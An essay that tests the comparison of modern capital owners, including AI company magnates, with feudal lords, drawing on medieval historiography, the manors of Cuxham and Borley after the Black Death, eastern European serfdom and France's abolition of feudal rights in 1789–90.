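# The comparison of capital owners with feudal lords, and where it misleads

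## What feudal lords held and what owners of capital hold

Since the nineteenth century, writers have compared the owners of factories, corporations and, lately, AI companies with the feudal lords of medieval Europe. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), for example, the columnist Joel Kotkin likens technology magnates' dealings with politicians to the barons' dealings with King John at Runnymede, the meadow where they made him accept Magna Carta in 1215. The claim is that a handful of people own so much that they now hold the real power instead of the elected government. Part of Kotkin's evidence is that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. This comparison is loose because a company's market value is the price investors put on all its future profits, while economists usually measure a country by what it produces in a year. Neither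 number measures whether a company can try a thief or raise an army, as a baron could.

Two months before Kotkin, the American populist writer Jim Hightower used the word "feudalism" in a different sense. In *Big Tech Is Building a New Feudalism*, Hightower (2026) says that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others will use AI to impose a feudal rule "over the rest of us". Kotkin's comparison concerns the relationship between lords and their king, while Hightower's concerns the relationship between lords and the people below them. These relationships were quite different in the Middle Ages, but most modern comparisons don't distinguish between them.

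### Lords, vassals and peasants

In the traditional account, a knight in twelfth-century northern France might hold a fief from a count. A fief was land, or sometimes an income, held from a superior in return for service, often military. The count was the knight's lord and the knight was his vassal, though both were free men of the fighting class. The vassal owed loyalty and service, and the lord owed protection and upkeep. In the usual textbook picture, which the historian Rosemary Horrox summarises in *No More Feudalism*, a review for the *London Review of Books*, these grants formed a pyramid. Only the man at the top fully owned his land, and everyone below held it from the person above. Horrox adds that holdings still tended to become hereditary, because people badly wanted to leave land to their children.

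The knight holds his fief as the count's vassal, but peasants do the farming that provides his living. The fief includes a manor, an estate through which a lord drew rent, labour and court fees from the people living on it. Some of these people are free tenants. Others are serfs, called villeins in English records, unfree peasants who owed dues and labour and could not lawfully leave without the lord's consent. The knight is lord to all of them. They have no fief, and most were born into the relationship.

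Vassals had more means than villeins of resisting a lord who behaved badly. A vassal had a horse, weapons, land and friends in the same position, and a group of such men could force a king to accept terms. A villein with a complaint about his holding generally had to take it to the lord's own court. Magna Carta gave its best-known protections to free men, which left villeins out. Calling a technology chief a baron therefore suggests a powerful man who can defy his nominal superior, while calling an employer a feudal lord suggests that his workers have nowhere to appeal.

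Confusion between lords' relations with their vassals and their relations with peasants is common and fairly old. The summary in *What Was Feudalism?* (Pruitt, 2025), an explainer on the History Channel's website, describes an exchange of land for loyalty and military service "between lords and peasants", though it was knights who made this exchange with lords. The English medievalist Susan Reynolds traced one source of the confusion to the French Revolution. In *The History of the Idea of Lehnswesen* (2017), whose title uses the German word for the system of fiefs, she pointed out that the "feudal rights" the revolutionaries abolished were landowners' rights over peasant tenants and had nothing to do with nobles and their vassals.

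### The political and the economic meaning

The word feudalism has a political and an economic meaning. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov explains both in a 2022 New Left Review essay that argues against the idea of a digital feudalism.

In the political sense, feudalism is an order in which lords privately held public powers such as courts and armed force, and personal allegiance tied them together. The American medievalist Joseph Strayer described its core as "public power in private hands". Perry Anderson, a British Marxist historian, coined the term parcelised sovereignty for the same condition, in which landholders split public authority among themselves and no single state held it. Men accused of theft in neighbouring valleys would come before different lords, with the king perhaps hardly involved. In this sense, the opposite of a feudal subject is a citizen, who has rules that the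 local strongman did not write and a court that the strongman does not own.

In the economic sense, which comes from Karl Marx and his followers, feudalism is an economy in which lords use legal or physical compulsion to take part of what peasants produce. *How Did the Feudal Economy Work?*, by the medievalist Chris Wickham (2021), describes peasant families who work the land, own or control what they need to do so, and mostly decide what to grow. Because they could feed themselves without a lord, the lord has to take his share under at least an implicit threat of violence. He takes it as labour on his own fields, as produce, or as money where markets are developed enough for peasants to earn coins. Marxists call this extra-economic coercion, meaning the taking of income by force, law or status. Wickham notes that actual violence over rent was less common than the threat, because custom had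 made rent routine. Tax collectors met more resistance and used more force.

Factory workers, by contrast, own no looms or land. They need wages to eat, so they sign a contract without anyone having to threaten them. The owner then directs their work hour by hour, which medieval lords seldom managed to do for long. Under the economic meaning of feudalism, then, the opposite of a feudal peasant is a wage worker, who is compelled to work by the need to buy food rather than by the lord's force.

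The same place can be feudal in one of the two meanings and not in the other. Wickham counts states that tax peasants among his "lords", so a centralised empire with salaried officials can have a feudal economy while being politically about as far from feudalism as a premodern society could get. A mining company that runs its own police and courts but pays ordinary wages is feudal politically but not economically. Anderson tried to combine the two meanings. A passage that appears to be his, reproduced in *Wickham on "feudalism"* (2021), starts from peasants whom the law ties to the soil and a class of lords who privately control the land. His idea of parcelised sovereignty then describes how those lords governed.

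The contrast with the factory is also less sharp than the simple model suggests. Ghosh (2023), in *Chris Wickham on 'The Economic Logic of Medieval Societies'*, accepts the model for the period up to about 1200 but argues that from the thirteenth century many peasants, and poorer people below them, depended on markets to live. If that is right, quite a few medieval villagers felt the kind of economic pressure that Marxists associate with capitalism while they still had a lord. Wickham's distinction still holds, because a lord could also fine and evict people on the basis of status, a power no employer has. But the presence of markets cannot by itself show that an economy has left feudalism behind.

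### The quarrel over the word

Many medieval historians would rather that nobody used the word "feudalism", which medieval people did not use themselves. In the 1880s, the English legal historian Frederic Maitland made the point that scholars had built the concept of a feudal system. He joked that Henry Spelman, a seventeenth-century antiquarian, had introduced the feudal system into England, and that it reached its most perfect development in the middle of the eighteenth century.

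Two definitions of feudalism dominated the twentieth century. Marc Bloch, the French historian whose *Feudal Society* appeared in 1939 and 1940, defined it broadly. He listed a subject peasantry, fiefs instead of salaries, the supremacy of a class of specialised warriors, personal ties of obedience and protection, and fragmented authority, with the family and the state surviving alongside. The Belgian François-Louis Ganshof defined it much more narrowly, as a set of legal obligations between two free men. The vassal owed obedience and mainly military service, and the lord owed protection and maintenance, usually by granting a fief. This definition leaves out both peasants and private courts. Ganshof accepted that lords often had courts, but held that granting a fief did not require giving the vassal any power of judgement. Strayer took almost the contrary view, and for a time treated governmental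 rights attached to lordship as the one essential feature of feudalism.

The American medievalist Elizabeth Brown began her attack on the whole idea of feudalism with this disorder. Brown (1974) argued in *The Tyranny of a Construct* that definitions multiplied and that everyone who used one then hedged it. Even Bloch conceded that no part of Europe was completely feudalised. Historians wrote of feudalism as if it were a creature that spread, flourished, declined and died, and they graded countries by how close each had come to a perfect example. They defended the term as a teaching aid while admitting that students would later have to unlearn it.

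The economic historian Michael Postan made the best argument for keeping the word "feudalism". He said that all intelligent talk needs general terms, and that "feudalism" is no different from "war" or "agriculture". Brown replied that people who disagree about borderline cases of "war" still agree on the central ones, because the word groups things that are really alike. Historians who use "feudalism", she argued, each choose a few features of a complicated society according to taste. Her reply is strong against anyone who uses the word without defining it, but rather weaker against someone who says exactly which features they mean.

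Brown's most useful evidence is Georges Duby's 1953 study of the Mâconnais, a small area of Burgundy within the supposed heartland of classical feudalism. Duby found no pyramid of vassals there. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries private lords held the courts, but most land was free property, held from no superior. By the thirteenth century most land was held in ties of dependence, but kings and princes had taken public authority back. Private jurisdiction and dependent landholding, which the word "feudalism" combines, came one after the other. Finding one feudal trait in a modern company is therefore no reason to expect the rest. Brown wanted historians to use "feudal" only for matters concerning fiefs and to abandon "feudalism", which she called a tyrant.

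Twenty years later Reynolds challenged the concept of the fief itself in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994). In part of her argument she traced how the concept developed. In 1037 the emperor Conrad II, while besieging Milan, settled a dispute between the archbishop and laymen who held church land by ruling that the laymen could lose it only by the judgement of their equals. Lawyers in Lombardy argued over the ruling, and in the twelfth century their discussions went into a compilation, the *Libri Feudorum*. A few speculative sentences near its start said that lords had first granted fiefs at will, then for life, and only later as hereditary property. University students read the compilation alongside Roman law. In the sixteenth century French lawyers debating the origins of noble property took this speculation for history, and historians in England and Germany later applied it to their own countries.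 Reynolds concluded that the standard picture of fiefs and vassals owed more to these academic lawyers than to any record of how medieval people held land. She accepted that the features on Bloch's list had existed, but in different places and centuries, and never as a package. She made an exception for the Marxist concept, which she thought simple and well attested, since landlords and peasants plainly had opposed interests and landlords had the upper hand in government.

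Brown and Reynolds largely persuaded specialists that the word "feudalism" is a problem. In a 2009 survey the medievalist Richard Abels reported a growing consensus for banning it from monographs, textbooks and classrooms, although he says on his podcast 'Tis But a Scratch that it may still have some use. According to the textbook entry in Macmillan's *Terms of History*, some historians now call feudalism a myth, while others speak of "feudalisms". In Turbulent Priests' *The Forms of Feudalism*, Sheffield medievalists argue that "Europe" and "society" are loaded words too, and that dropping a word would only hide the influence of the people who used it. They recommend keeping "feudalism" if it helps, defining it, and remembering that feudalism itself never did anything.

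Social scientists kept using the word "feudalism" despite objections to it. In Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, the economic historian Mark Koyama gives the example of a 2013 article by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney. They found that from around the tenth century, rulers in Western Europe began to stay in power longer than rulers in the Islamic Middle East. They attributed this to European rulers raising armies from landholders, who brought their own men and equipment and so had an independent base of power. Koyama counted 319 citations of the article, almost all by other social scientists. He admits that its brief historical account contains mistakes, such as dating heavy cavalry charges too early. Still, neither the finding about reigns nor the proposed cause depends on the word "feudalism", since the cause can be described in terms of who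 supplied the soldiers.

### What owners of capital hold

Capital means everything productive except human labour, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres, together with the shares that give ownership of it. Taken literally, this definition includes a medieval lord's fields and mill. The difference between a lord and an owner of capital therefore lies in the legal rights and duties attached to what they hold, not in the objects themselves.

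An owner of capital can sell freely. A share in a listed company changes hands in seconds, without a ceremony or the consent of the other owners. Capital is also easy to divide. A large company may have billions of shares, and a teacher whose pension fund holds some of them owns a small part of it. She can collect her part of the dividends without owing the company any service. In the traditional account, by contrast, a fief was a personal arrangement between two men, and the lord granted it in return for the other man's loyalty and ability to fight.

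Whoever acquired an English manor also acquired the right to hold a manor court and keep the fines. Buying a warehouse does not give the owner that right, and if a worker steals from it, the owner has to call the public police. Some owners have had police powers in practice, especially in company towns, but those powers did not come with the property. A government either granted them or ignored it when owners took them.

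Reynolds objected to historians' common claim that fiefs were "conditional" property, subject to obligations, while modern property is complete. She argued that this claim rests on very little study of how property works in either period, and that all property is conditional, since a claim becomes a right only when some recognised authority upholds it. A shareholder's stake, too, is worth what the courts will enforce. England also fits this contrast badly. From the twelfth century the king's courts kept virtually all jurisdiction over free land and serious crime, so an English lord's position towards his free tenants came to look much like a property right, though his position towards his villeins did not. The most reliable difference between lordship and capital is the lord's power over people through a court and an inherited status, and that power affected peasants far more than vassals.

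Owners of capital have more authority over how work is done than lords had. A lord collected his dues and mostly let ploughmen decide how to plough. An employer sets the hours, method and pace of work, and may now use software to do so. A lord, however, had more control over a villein's life outside work than an employer has over a worker's.

Owners of capital are also not a separate caste living on income from capital alone. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman 2026) reports that roughly 30 per cent of the best-paid tenth of Americans, or 3 per cent of the population, are in the top tenth for both earnings from work and income from capital. In Mexico the figure is below 1 per cent of the population. This suggests that many rich Americans, unlike medieval lords, are rich partly because they hold highly paid jobs. But 3 per cent of Americans is about ten million people, mostly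 well-off professionals and managers, so the figure is weak evidence about the few dozen people Kotkin and Hightower have in mind.

### Five questions

Medievalists who stopped using the concept of feudalism still had to describe the relationships between people. The newsletter Modern Medieval, drawing on Reynolds, proposes starting by asking what relationships a person lived in at a given time and place, and what rights, obligations and freedom to act came with them. The same approach suits the comparison with capital, since it allows a manor to be compared with an app store without first agreeing on what feudalism was. Five questions cover most of what writers mean when they call an owner of capital a lord.

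1. **Does ownership carry public power?** The owner may have a court, a police force or soldiers, or may have to rely on the state's. This decides whether people can appeal to anyone above the owner.

2. **Can people leave?** A law may forbid it, as with villeins, or debt, distance and the lack of an alternative may make it too costly. An owner whose people can go elsewhere has to keep his demands below the point at which they do.

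3. **How is income taken?** A lord could use extra-economic coercion. A firm normally earns profit, which is what it has left after paying its costs and which it has to win against competitors. An owner may also collect rent in the economist's wide sense, income from controlling access to something others need, beyond what is required to have it supplied. The answer shows whether the owner must offer something in return.

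4. **Does the owner need these people?** Lords needed peasants to work the land and vassals to fight. People whom an owner needs can refuse and be missed, and that gives them a bargaining position even where the law gives them none.

5. **How is the position kept or lost?** Inheritance, royal favour, war, bankruptcy, a hostile takeover and a new competitor have all made or unmade owners. The answer shows how long one family or firm can stay on top, and who is able to bring it down.

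## An English manor before and after the Black Death

Cuxham is a village of about 500 acres in Oxfordshire, at the foot of the Chiltern hills. Merton College, Oxford, became its lord in 1271 and still owned most of the land in 2015. The fellows of the college visited regularly, supervised the harvest and kept the accounts. British History Online's *Cuxham* (2016) uses these records to describe what the lord got out of the village in the decades around 1300 and what happened after the Black Death. The plague reached Cuxham early in 1349 and killed most of the people who worked the land.

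### Who held England's land

Wigod of Wallingford, an English landowner, held Cuxham in 1066, the year of the Norman Conquest. By 1086, when William the Conqueror's officials compiled Domesday Book, a survey of landholding, the manor belonged to Miles Crispin, one of William's followers. Much the same happened almost everywhere. In *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, Baxter and Lewis matched the names in the survey to individual people and estimated that English landholders kept only about 8 per cent of the kingdom's landed wealth.

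Landed wealth here means the yearly income each manor yielded to its lord, so it excludes whatever the peasants kept for themselves. On that measure the king had 23 per cent. He and the fifteen richest lords who held directly from him had almost half, and about 150 people had nine tenths. In 1066 the richest 63 people had held half, although the officials recorded lordship before the conquest less fully, which exaggerates the change. The great lords also granted much of their land to followers. Counting only the land each person kept in hand, the richest 50 to 60 people held half. *Life in the 11th Century*, on a popular Domesday website, gives a rougher split by type of holder: 17 per cent for the king and his family, 26 per cent for bishops and abbots, and 54 per cent for lay barons.

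These lords owed their position to the king, and he charged them for it. When a lord who held land directly from him died, the estate went back to the king until the heir agreed a price for it. Charges of this general kind made up about a third of the income of William's son Henry I. A lord could also go broke. Stephen Chenduit, whose family held Cuxham in the thirteenth century, fell heavily into debt and in 1268 sold the manor to Walter de Merton, who used it to endow his new college. A college does not die or pass its land to an heir who might squander it, which helps to explain why Merton kept the manor for the next seven centuries.

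### What a villein household owed

*Merton College, Oxford* (Bailey 2014) uses a 1298 survey of Cuxham that lists 21 villein tenants and only five free ones. Thirteen of the villeins held 12 acres each, and the other eight were cottagers. A household with 12 acres owed Merton College two days' work a week, or about 100 days a year, and the villein could send a son or a hired man in his place. The villeins' labour was worth £6 or £7 a year in all, or roughly 10s for each of the thirteen larger holdings (a pound had 20 shillings, written s, and a shilling had 12 pence, written d).

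Money rents were light. In the year from July 1316, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Account of the Manor of Cuxham, 1316-17*, the whole village paid under £2 in fixed rents, and the manor court brought in 3s 7d, less than 2d per tenant. Occasional charges were heavier. When the villein Adam atte Hethe died, the college took his copper pot as a heriot, the lord's claim on a dead tenant's goods, and sold it for 2s. Thomas Canon then paid 40s to take over Adam's land, about four years' worth of labour dues.

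To put a price on every yearly due, it is easier to turn to Borley in Essex, where a jury of tenants described the manor under oath in 1308. The Foxearth and District Local History Society's *The Extent of the Manor of Borley* prints their testimony. One of the jurors, Richard at Mere, held 20 acres as a villein and so swore to his own obligations:

| What Richard owed each year | Value |
|---|---|
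| Money at three dates in the year, and a hen at Christmas | 7s 4d |
| Three works a week for 41 weeks, at ½d each | 5s 1½d |
| Ploughing four acres of the lord's land | 1s 9d |
| 24 works in the harvest, at 1d each | 2s |
| Total | about 16s |

The table leaves out a small extra plot for which Richard owed further work. He also had to pay merchet, a fee for permission to marry off a daughter, which the lord could set as he liked. Richard's heir would have to hand over the best animal, or 2s 6d if there was none, and then pay for the right to inherit. In return, Richard had some customary claims on the lord. Villeins who mowed the great meadow shared a ram, a cheese, three bushels of wheat and a morning's milk from the lord's cows, and a widow kept all of her husband's holding.

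Richard owed as much as he did because of his legal status, much more than because of his land. His neighbour William Joy, a free man, held 20 acres and some meadow for 1s a year. Henry of Latheley, also free, paid 3s 6d for 50 acres. Old free rents like these had not changed since earlier generations fixed them, but a newer free tenant might pay far more. Reginald Crummlond paid 10s for 12 acres.

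The lord took the equivalent of perhaps a third of Richard's crop, but this estimate rests on assumptions because nobody recorded peasant harvests at Borley. If Richard left a third of his land fallow, harvested ten bushels an acre from the rest, and kept two and a half of them as seed, he had about 12 quarters of grain left (a quarter is eight bushels). At 4s a quarter, a plausible average for the period, his crop was worth 49s, and the lord's 16s was a third of it. The share rises to about 44 per cent if grain sold at 3s and falls to about 27 per cent if it sold at 5s. The church also took a tenth as tithe. Income from animals and wages would lower the lord's share, and more than half of what Richard owed was working time, which a household with grown sons could spare more easily. Michael Postan, who thought villeins worse off than this, put the lord's share of a typical villein's output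 near half.

Historians disagree about how far lords could raise these dues. The law gave villeins very little protection. Lawyers held that a lord could impose tallage, a tax on villeins, whenever he wanted and at any level. Postan thought it almost as heavy as the rent. But Bailey, in *Tallage-at-Will in Later Medieval England*, found from manorial records that by about 1300 tallage had become a fixed and predictable sum in most places, and that many small manors never levied it. Kanzaka (2003), in *Villein rents in thirteenth–century England*, reached a similar conclusion about rents, using a royal survey of four counties made in 1279 and 1280. Custom mattered most, and the lord's power was decisive only on church estates in Huntingdonshire. Villeins usually paid less than free tenants whose rents followed the market. Richard's 16s fits this pattern, since the jurors thought the lord could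 lease similar land at 12d an acre, or 20s for 20 acres. John Hatcher had argued in 1981 that population growth threatened peasants more than lords did, because it pushed up the price of land.

Merton's court at Cuxham dealt with tenancies and farming. For petty policing the villagers had to attend another lord's court at Chalgrove, so even this small village was under two private authorities. Private justice was harsher at Borley, where the prior of Christ Church, Canterbury, had the right to judge thieves caught there and kept a gallows at Radbridge. Borley's villagers still had to send men to appear before the king's judges.

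Before the plague, the ban on villeins leaving without the lord's consent probably stopped few people from going. Land was short, other lords had plenty of applicants, and a man who gave up 12 acres might become a labourer at a penny a day. Lords still depended on their peasants. At Cuxham, rents and court profits made up only about £5 of a yearly gross income of £60. Most of the rest came from grain grown on the demesne, the land the lord farmed for himself. Six to nine full-time servants worked it, together with the villeins and hired hands. (Merton also let out a water mill, and critics now compare Apple's App Store to such mills.) The college needed the villagers mainly for their labour, which an owner whose machines could do everything would not need.

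### Fewer hands for the same land

The plague killed between a third and a half of the people of England but left the land as it was. A standard economic formula gives an estimate of the effect on wages. Suppose that output is proportional to the square root of the product of land and labour, which gives land and labour half the output each. If labour falls by 40 per cent, output falls by 23 per cent, because the square root of 0.6 is about 0.77. With 60 per cent of the old workforce producing 77 per cent of the old output, each worker produces 29 per cent more. If employers compete for workers, the wage also rises by 29 per cent, while the total rent of land falls by 23 per cent. The formula assumes that land and labour can replace each other fairly easily. If they do so half as easily, the wage rises by about 56 per cent.

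A villein did not automatically get that rise in wages, because he owed the lord his days of work. His 100 days on the lord's fields were worth about 8s 4d before the plague, at a penny a day, and would be worth 10s 9d after it. A lord who could still make him work would gain the difference. The shortage of workers therefore gave the lord more reason to compel him and the villein more reason to leave.

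Merton College, the lord of Cuxham, lost much of its income from the manor after the Black Death. All twelve villeins living there died in 1349. By 1352 four of the eight cottagers had also died, and nine of the thirteen larger holdings were empty. The adult population fell from more than 110 in the late 1340s to 38 in 1377. Labour services virtually ceased, so the college had to hire more workers, and it struggled to find a reliable man to run the farm. The manor's profit fell from an average of just over £40 a year in the first half of the century to £10 13s. in 1354–5. In 1359 Merton stopped farming the manor itself and leased it out, and two years later the village rector took it for £20 a year, about half the old profit. The formula's 23 per cent loss is much too small for this manor, partly because Cuxham lost far more than 40 per cent of its people and partly because the college had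 relied on unpaid labour.

Rents followed a similar pattern over a longer period. In 1438, arable at Borley was valued at 3d an acre and meadow at 2s, according to *Borley*, a page of inquests into the lands of people who had died. Jurors in 1308 had valued them at 12d and 5s. The comparison is rough because the two documents seem to describe different manors in the same parish, and such inquests often undervalued land.

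Money wages rose at once. In the series Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins published in 1955, a building craftsman in southern England earned about 3d a day in the 1340s and 5d in the 1360s, while a labourer's pay rose from 1½d to 3d. Those rises are well above 29 per cent. But prices rose too, and the economic historian John Munro argued that most workers could buy little more than before until the 1370s. By the middle of the fifteenth century, real wages were roughly double their level before the plague. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), estimate that the English population had by then fallen from 4.8 million to 1.9 million. With 60 per cent fewer workers, the simple formula gives a wage rise of 58 per cent, which is in the right direction but too small.

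Employers tried to stop this by law. In June 1349, with the plague still spreading, Edward III's council issued the Ordinance of Labourers. Able-bodied people under sixty with no other living had to work for anyone who asked them, at the wages usual before the plague. Lords had first claim on their own villeins. Workers who left before the end of their term could go to prison, and employers who paid too much faced penalties. In 1351 Parliament added the Statute of Labourers, with a list of maximum rates. Weeders and haymakers were to get a penny a day, the same as Merton had paid its weeders in 1316–17. The limit for threshing a quarter of wheat was 2½d, less than the 3d or 4d Merton had paid, though 1316–17 was a famine year.

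The penalties on employers show that landowners had trouble holding pay down together. All of them would have gained if nobody paid above the old rate, but a landowner with grain rotting in the field or an empty holding gained by offering a little more or by not asking where a new tenant had come from. The historian Bertha Putnam showed in 1908 that royal justices enforced the laws with some energy in the 1350s, which may have slowed the rise in wages. But the justices could not police every bargain, and the men who needed workers were often those who had asked for the laws.

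Neither king nor Parliament abolished villeinage in the Middle Ages. In 1381 rebels from Essex and Kent demanded that Richard II end it and let land at 4d an acre. He agreed, then went back on his word once the danger had passed. Lords instead let the services go one manor at a time. *Neifs and Villeins in Later Medieval England* (Coss, 2014) discusses a later register of Coventry Priory's tenants, in which the lord pardons the old labour services "as long as it pleases him", except at harvest. He kept the legal right in case he could use it again. On the whole he never could, and villein holdings turned into copyhold, a tenancy proved by a copy of the entry in the manor court's records. At Cuxham copyhold lasted until the 1840s, when the college bought the tenants out.

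The plague did not cause all of these changes. British History Online describes money payments replacing labour services in Oxfordshire as early as 1279. The survivors also did not benefit equally. In 1466, four of Cuxham's twelve tenants held only a cottage, and by 1484 one tenant, William Parson, held 4½ of the 9¼ yardlands recorded (a yardland was about 24 acres).

### Why eastern Europe went the other way

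Workers were scarce in Poland and Russia too, and there lords and rulers bound them to the land. The Polish parliament ruled in 1496 that only one peasant a year could leave each village, and in 1520 it set a minimum of one day's labour a week for the lord. Russian law in 1497 let peasants leave only in the two weeks around St George's Day in late autumn. The government began suspending that right in the 1580s, and the code of 1649 bound peasants permanently and allowed lords to recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled.

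The American economist Evsey Domar offered an explanation in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). Where good land is free, a peasant can farm for himself and keep everything he grows. An employer must therefore pay him about that much, which leaves nothing for a landowner who does not work. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can. The American frontier had free land and free farmers, but few people could live by renting land out. In western Europe, once people had filled the land, lords could live on rent from free tenants. A ruler who wants a landowning class in a country with empty land has to take away the peasants' freedom.

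Russia's rulers wanted to ban peasants from moving, because their cavalrymen lived off the peasants on the land the tsar gave them. The lesser cavalrymen, with a few households each, petitioned for the ban because great landowners, who benefited from free movement, kept luring their peasants away with better terms. It took the state to stop lords competing for peasants, which the English justices had failed to do.

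Domar knew that England was a difficult case for his hypothesis. Land became plentiful there after 1349, and lords had strong reason to bring back full serfdom, but they did not succeed. The hypothesis explains why lords would want serfs when workers are scarce, but not under what conditions they will get them. Domar accepted that politics was needed to explain that.

Robert Brenner, an American Marxist historian, started from the same gap in a 1976 article that set off a long argument. He disputed the work of Postan and the French historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie, who had explained the fortunes of lords and peasants largely by the rise and fall of population. On Postan's account, lords with empty holdings had to compete for tenants, and serfdom dissolved. Brenner objected that if a shortage of tenants freed peasants in the west, it should have freed them in the east too. He argued that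 the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome. Villages in western Germany had managed their own commons and fought their lords over dues for centuries, and knew how to act together. East of the Elbe, settlers had arrived more recently under the direction of lords, each village usually had a single lord, and village institutions were weaker.

Postan and Hatcher replied in 1978 that they had never left lords' power out, and that Brenner was attacking a crude version of their view. Le Roy Ladurie said much the same of his own work. Their defence seems fair, but it concedes Brenner's main point that population alone cannot predict which way a country will go. A better objection is that the two halves of Europe did not suffer the same shock. In 2022 Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to track farming, and found that it continued or even grew in much of central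 and eastern Europe while it collapsed in parts of the west. The comparison between east and west is therefore less like an experiment than Brenner made it. His argument still applies to the later centuries, when eastern lords were short of workers and tightened their hold.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky put both sides into one model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). An employer can spend money on force, which makes refusing worse for the worker and so gets more work out of him for less pay. When workers become scarce, their output sells for more and force becomes more worthwhile, which is Domar's effect. Scarcity also improves what a worker could get in a town or from another employer. That makes him more expensive to hold and reduces the use of force, an effect close to Postan's. Which effect is larger depends on whether workers can actually take these alternatives, and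 a law that closes the towns or returns runaways can remove the second effect almost entirely.

In *Was Domar Right?* (2017), Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested this on 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour, so Domar's effect outweighed the opposing one. The effect was larger when they counted draught animals as part of the labour supply, and weaker where land was more plentiful. Because all the villages were in one country where serfdom was already established, the study can isolate the effect of scarcity but cannot explain why Bohemia had serfdom when England no longer did.

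Ogilvie's earlier work on Bohemia also raises a problem for Brenner. She found that villages there had active institutions of their own, but the richer peasants who ran them often helped the lord enforce his rules, so a village that could act together did not necessarily act against him. By law, a Bohemian serf also needed the lord's permission to move away, and other lords were supposed to send back anyone who came without it.

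## France in 1789 and the separation of property from public power

Unlike the Bohemian serfs, nearly all French peasants in the 1780s could lawfully leave their villages, and French lords had long since lost the power to raise armies. But a person could still buy, sell or bequeath a French lordship, and its owner often got a court along with the land and the rents. Between 1789 and 1793 lawmakers in Paris went through the lords' rights one by one and decided which were property and which were power over people. People who call capital feudal are, in effect, arguing about which of an owner's rights belong in each group today.

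### Owning a court or an office

At least two people had a claim to most French land in the eighteenth century. A peasant could farm a field, sell it or leave it to his children, while a lord had a superior right over the same field and collected dues from whoever held it. Many lords also owned the right to judge civil and criminal cases in the area. They chose the judges, although people could appeal to the king's courts. *The Aporias of Property* (Spitz, 2020) describes this as a confusion of property with sovereignty, since the right of justice usually went with a landed estate.

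By 1789 the kings had taken back most of the lords' public powers. *L'abolition des droits féodaux en France* (Clère 2005) describes what remained as mainly the lord's court and the powers attached to it, such as policing the village, checking weights and measures, and charging tolls. Peasants did not resent the lords any less for that. From about 1740 villages began suing to make lords produce the deeds behind their dues, and by Clère's account the villages always lost, because the lords had plenty of documents. People who were never caught then killed the lord's pigeons, broke his fences and sometimes murdered his gamekeepers.

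The king sold public offices in much the same way. A man who wanted to be a royal judge generally bought the post. From 1604 he could pay a yearly fee of one sixtieth of the post's value, which let him pass the post on to his heirs even if he died suddenly. Montesquieu, the political philosopher, inherited a senior judgeship in Bordeaux from his uncle in 1716 and sold it ten years later. In *The Spirit of the Laws* he defended the system, arguing that private ownership of public powers helped to stop a king from becoming a despot. He was partly right, since a king could not easily dismiss a judge who owned his post.

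### From grievances to the night of 4 August

Early in 1789 Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners (the Third Estate), and local assemblies all over France drew up lists of grievances for it. John Markoff, an American sociologist, and Gilbert Shapiro coded the demands in these lists. On average, parishes made 40 demands, assemblies of nobles made 158 and assemblies of the Third Estate made 234 (Markoff 1990, *Peasants Protest*).

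Villagers complained more about the monarchy and its taxes than about their lords. University of Oregon's *Top Ten Grievances on the Eve of Revolution*, a teaching page based on Markoff's later book, lists neither the lords' courts nor their right to levy dues among the ten most common subjects, even for rural parishes. This does not mean villagers were content with their lords. Markoff found that parishes were less likely than Third Estate assemblies to raise any particular right of the lords, but that those that did tended to want more drastic change. Clère adds that peasants often spoke in front of people they had reason to fear, and that a local notable often wrote down their grievances. Even so, he thinks hardly any parish asked for the abolition of all dues without compensation.

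In mid-July 1789, peasants in six or seven regions began attacking châteaux and abbeys. In the Mâconnais, in Burgundy, they burned the Talleyrand family's château at Sénozan, and several thousand men tried to take the abbey of Cluny. Improvised courts and royal officers put 33 of the rebels to death. The deputies, who had by now turned the Estates General into a National Assembly, did not want to send in the army, because the king commanded it and they would have been at his mercy afterwards.

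The deputies decided to make concessions to the peasants. A group of them arranged for the Duke of Aiguillon, a great nobleman, to make the opening proposal on the evening of 4 August, but the Viscount of Noailles spoke before him. Noailles proposed that everyone should pay taxes equally, that peasants should be able to buy out the lords' dues, and that forced labour and the remains of serfdom should be abolished without compensation. Other deputies proposed ending the lords' hunting rights, their courts and the sale of offices. Nobody had a written text, so turning the speeches into law took another week.

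The National Assembly adopted a decree on 11 August whose first sentence abolished the feudal system "completely". Of the dues people owed, however, it abolished without compensation only those that came from serfdom or personal servitude. People had to keep paying all the others until they had bought them out. Lords lost their courts without compensation, while judges and town officers who had bought their posts were to be compensated for losing them.

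### Sorting the dues

Guy-Jean-Baptiste Target, a lawyer and deputy, stated the principle behind this during the August debates. Property, he said, "can only exist over things", and no power of one man over others could be property. But he also held that the state had to pay full value for any property it took away, even if the property was harmful. By this reasoning, a lord was entitled to the price of a claim on land but to nothing for a power over people, because he had never owned that power. A great deal of money therefore depended on whether each due counted as a claim on land or a power over people.

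The Assembly asked a Feudal Committee to decide which dues were property. Eminent lawyers dominated the committee, chiefly Philippe-Antoine Merlin de Douai and François Tronchet. The resulting decree of 15 March 1790, printed in the Archives parlementaires as *Texte du décret général concernant les droits féodaux*, treated a due as property if a lord had originally granted land in return for it.

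Mainmorte was what remained of serfdom in France. Peasants under it had to live in one household with their family, "at the same fire and the same pot" in the customary phrase, or the lord could take their goods. The committee abolished it outright as a claim on persons. Some villages, however, had escaped mainmorte before the Revolution by accepting a permanent rent on their land. The committee treated those bargains as contracts and kept the rents, up to the level usual for other land in the lordship. Villagers whose grandparents had negotiated their freedom therefore still owed rent for it, while those freed by the Revolution did not.

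The mill monopoly, or *banalité*, obliged villagers to grind their grain at the lord's mill and pay his charge. The committee ended the obligation without compensation and put the mill under the protection of the law, so the lord kept the building and any customers who chose to come. A lord could claim payment for the lost monopoly if he proved that the village had agreed to it in return for something real, such as the use of his woods, and not just a promise to keep the mill in good repair.

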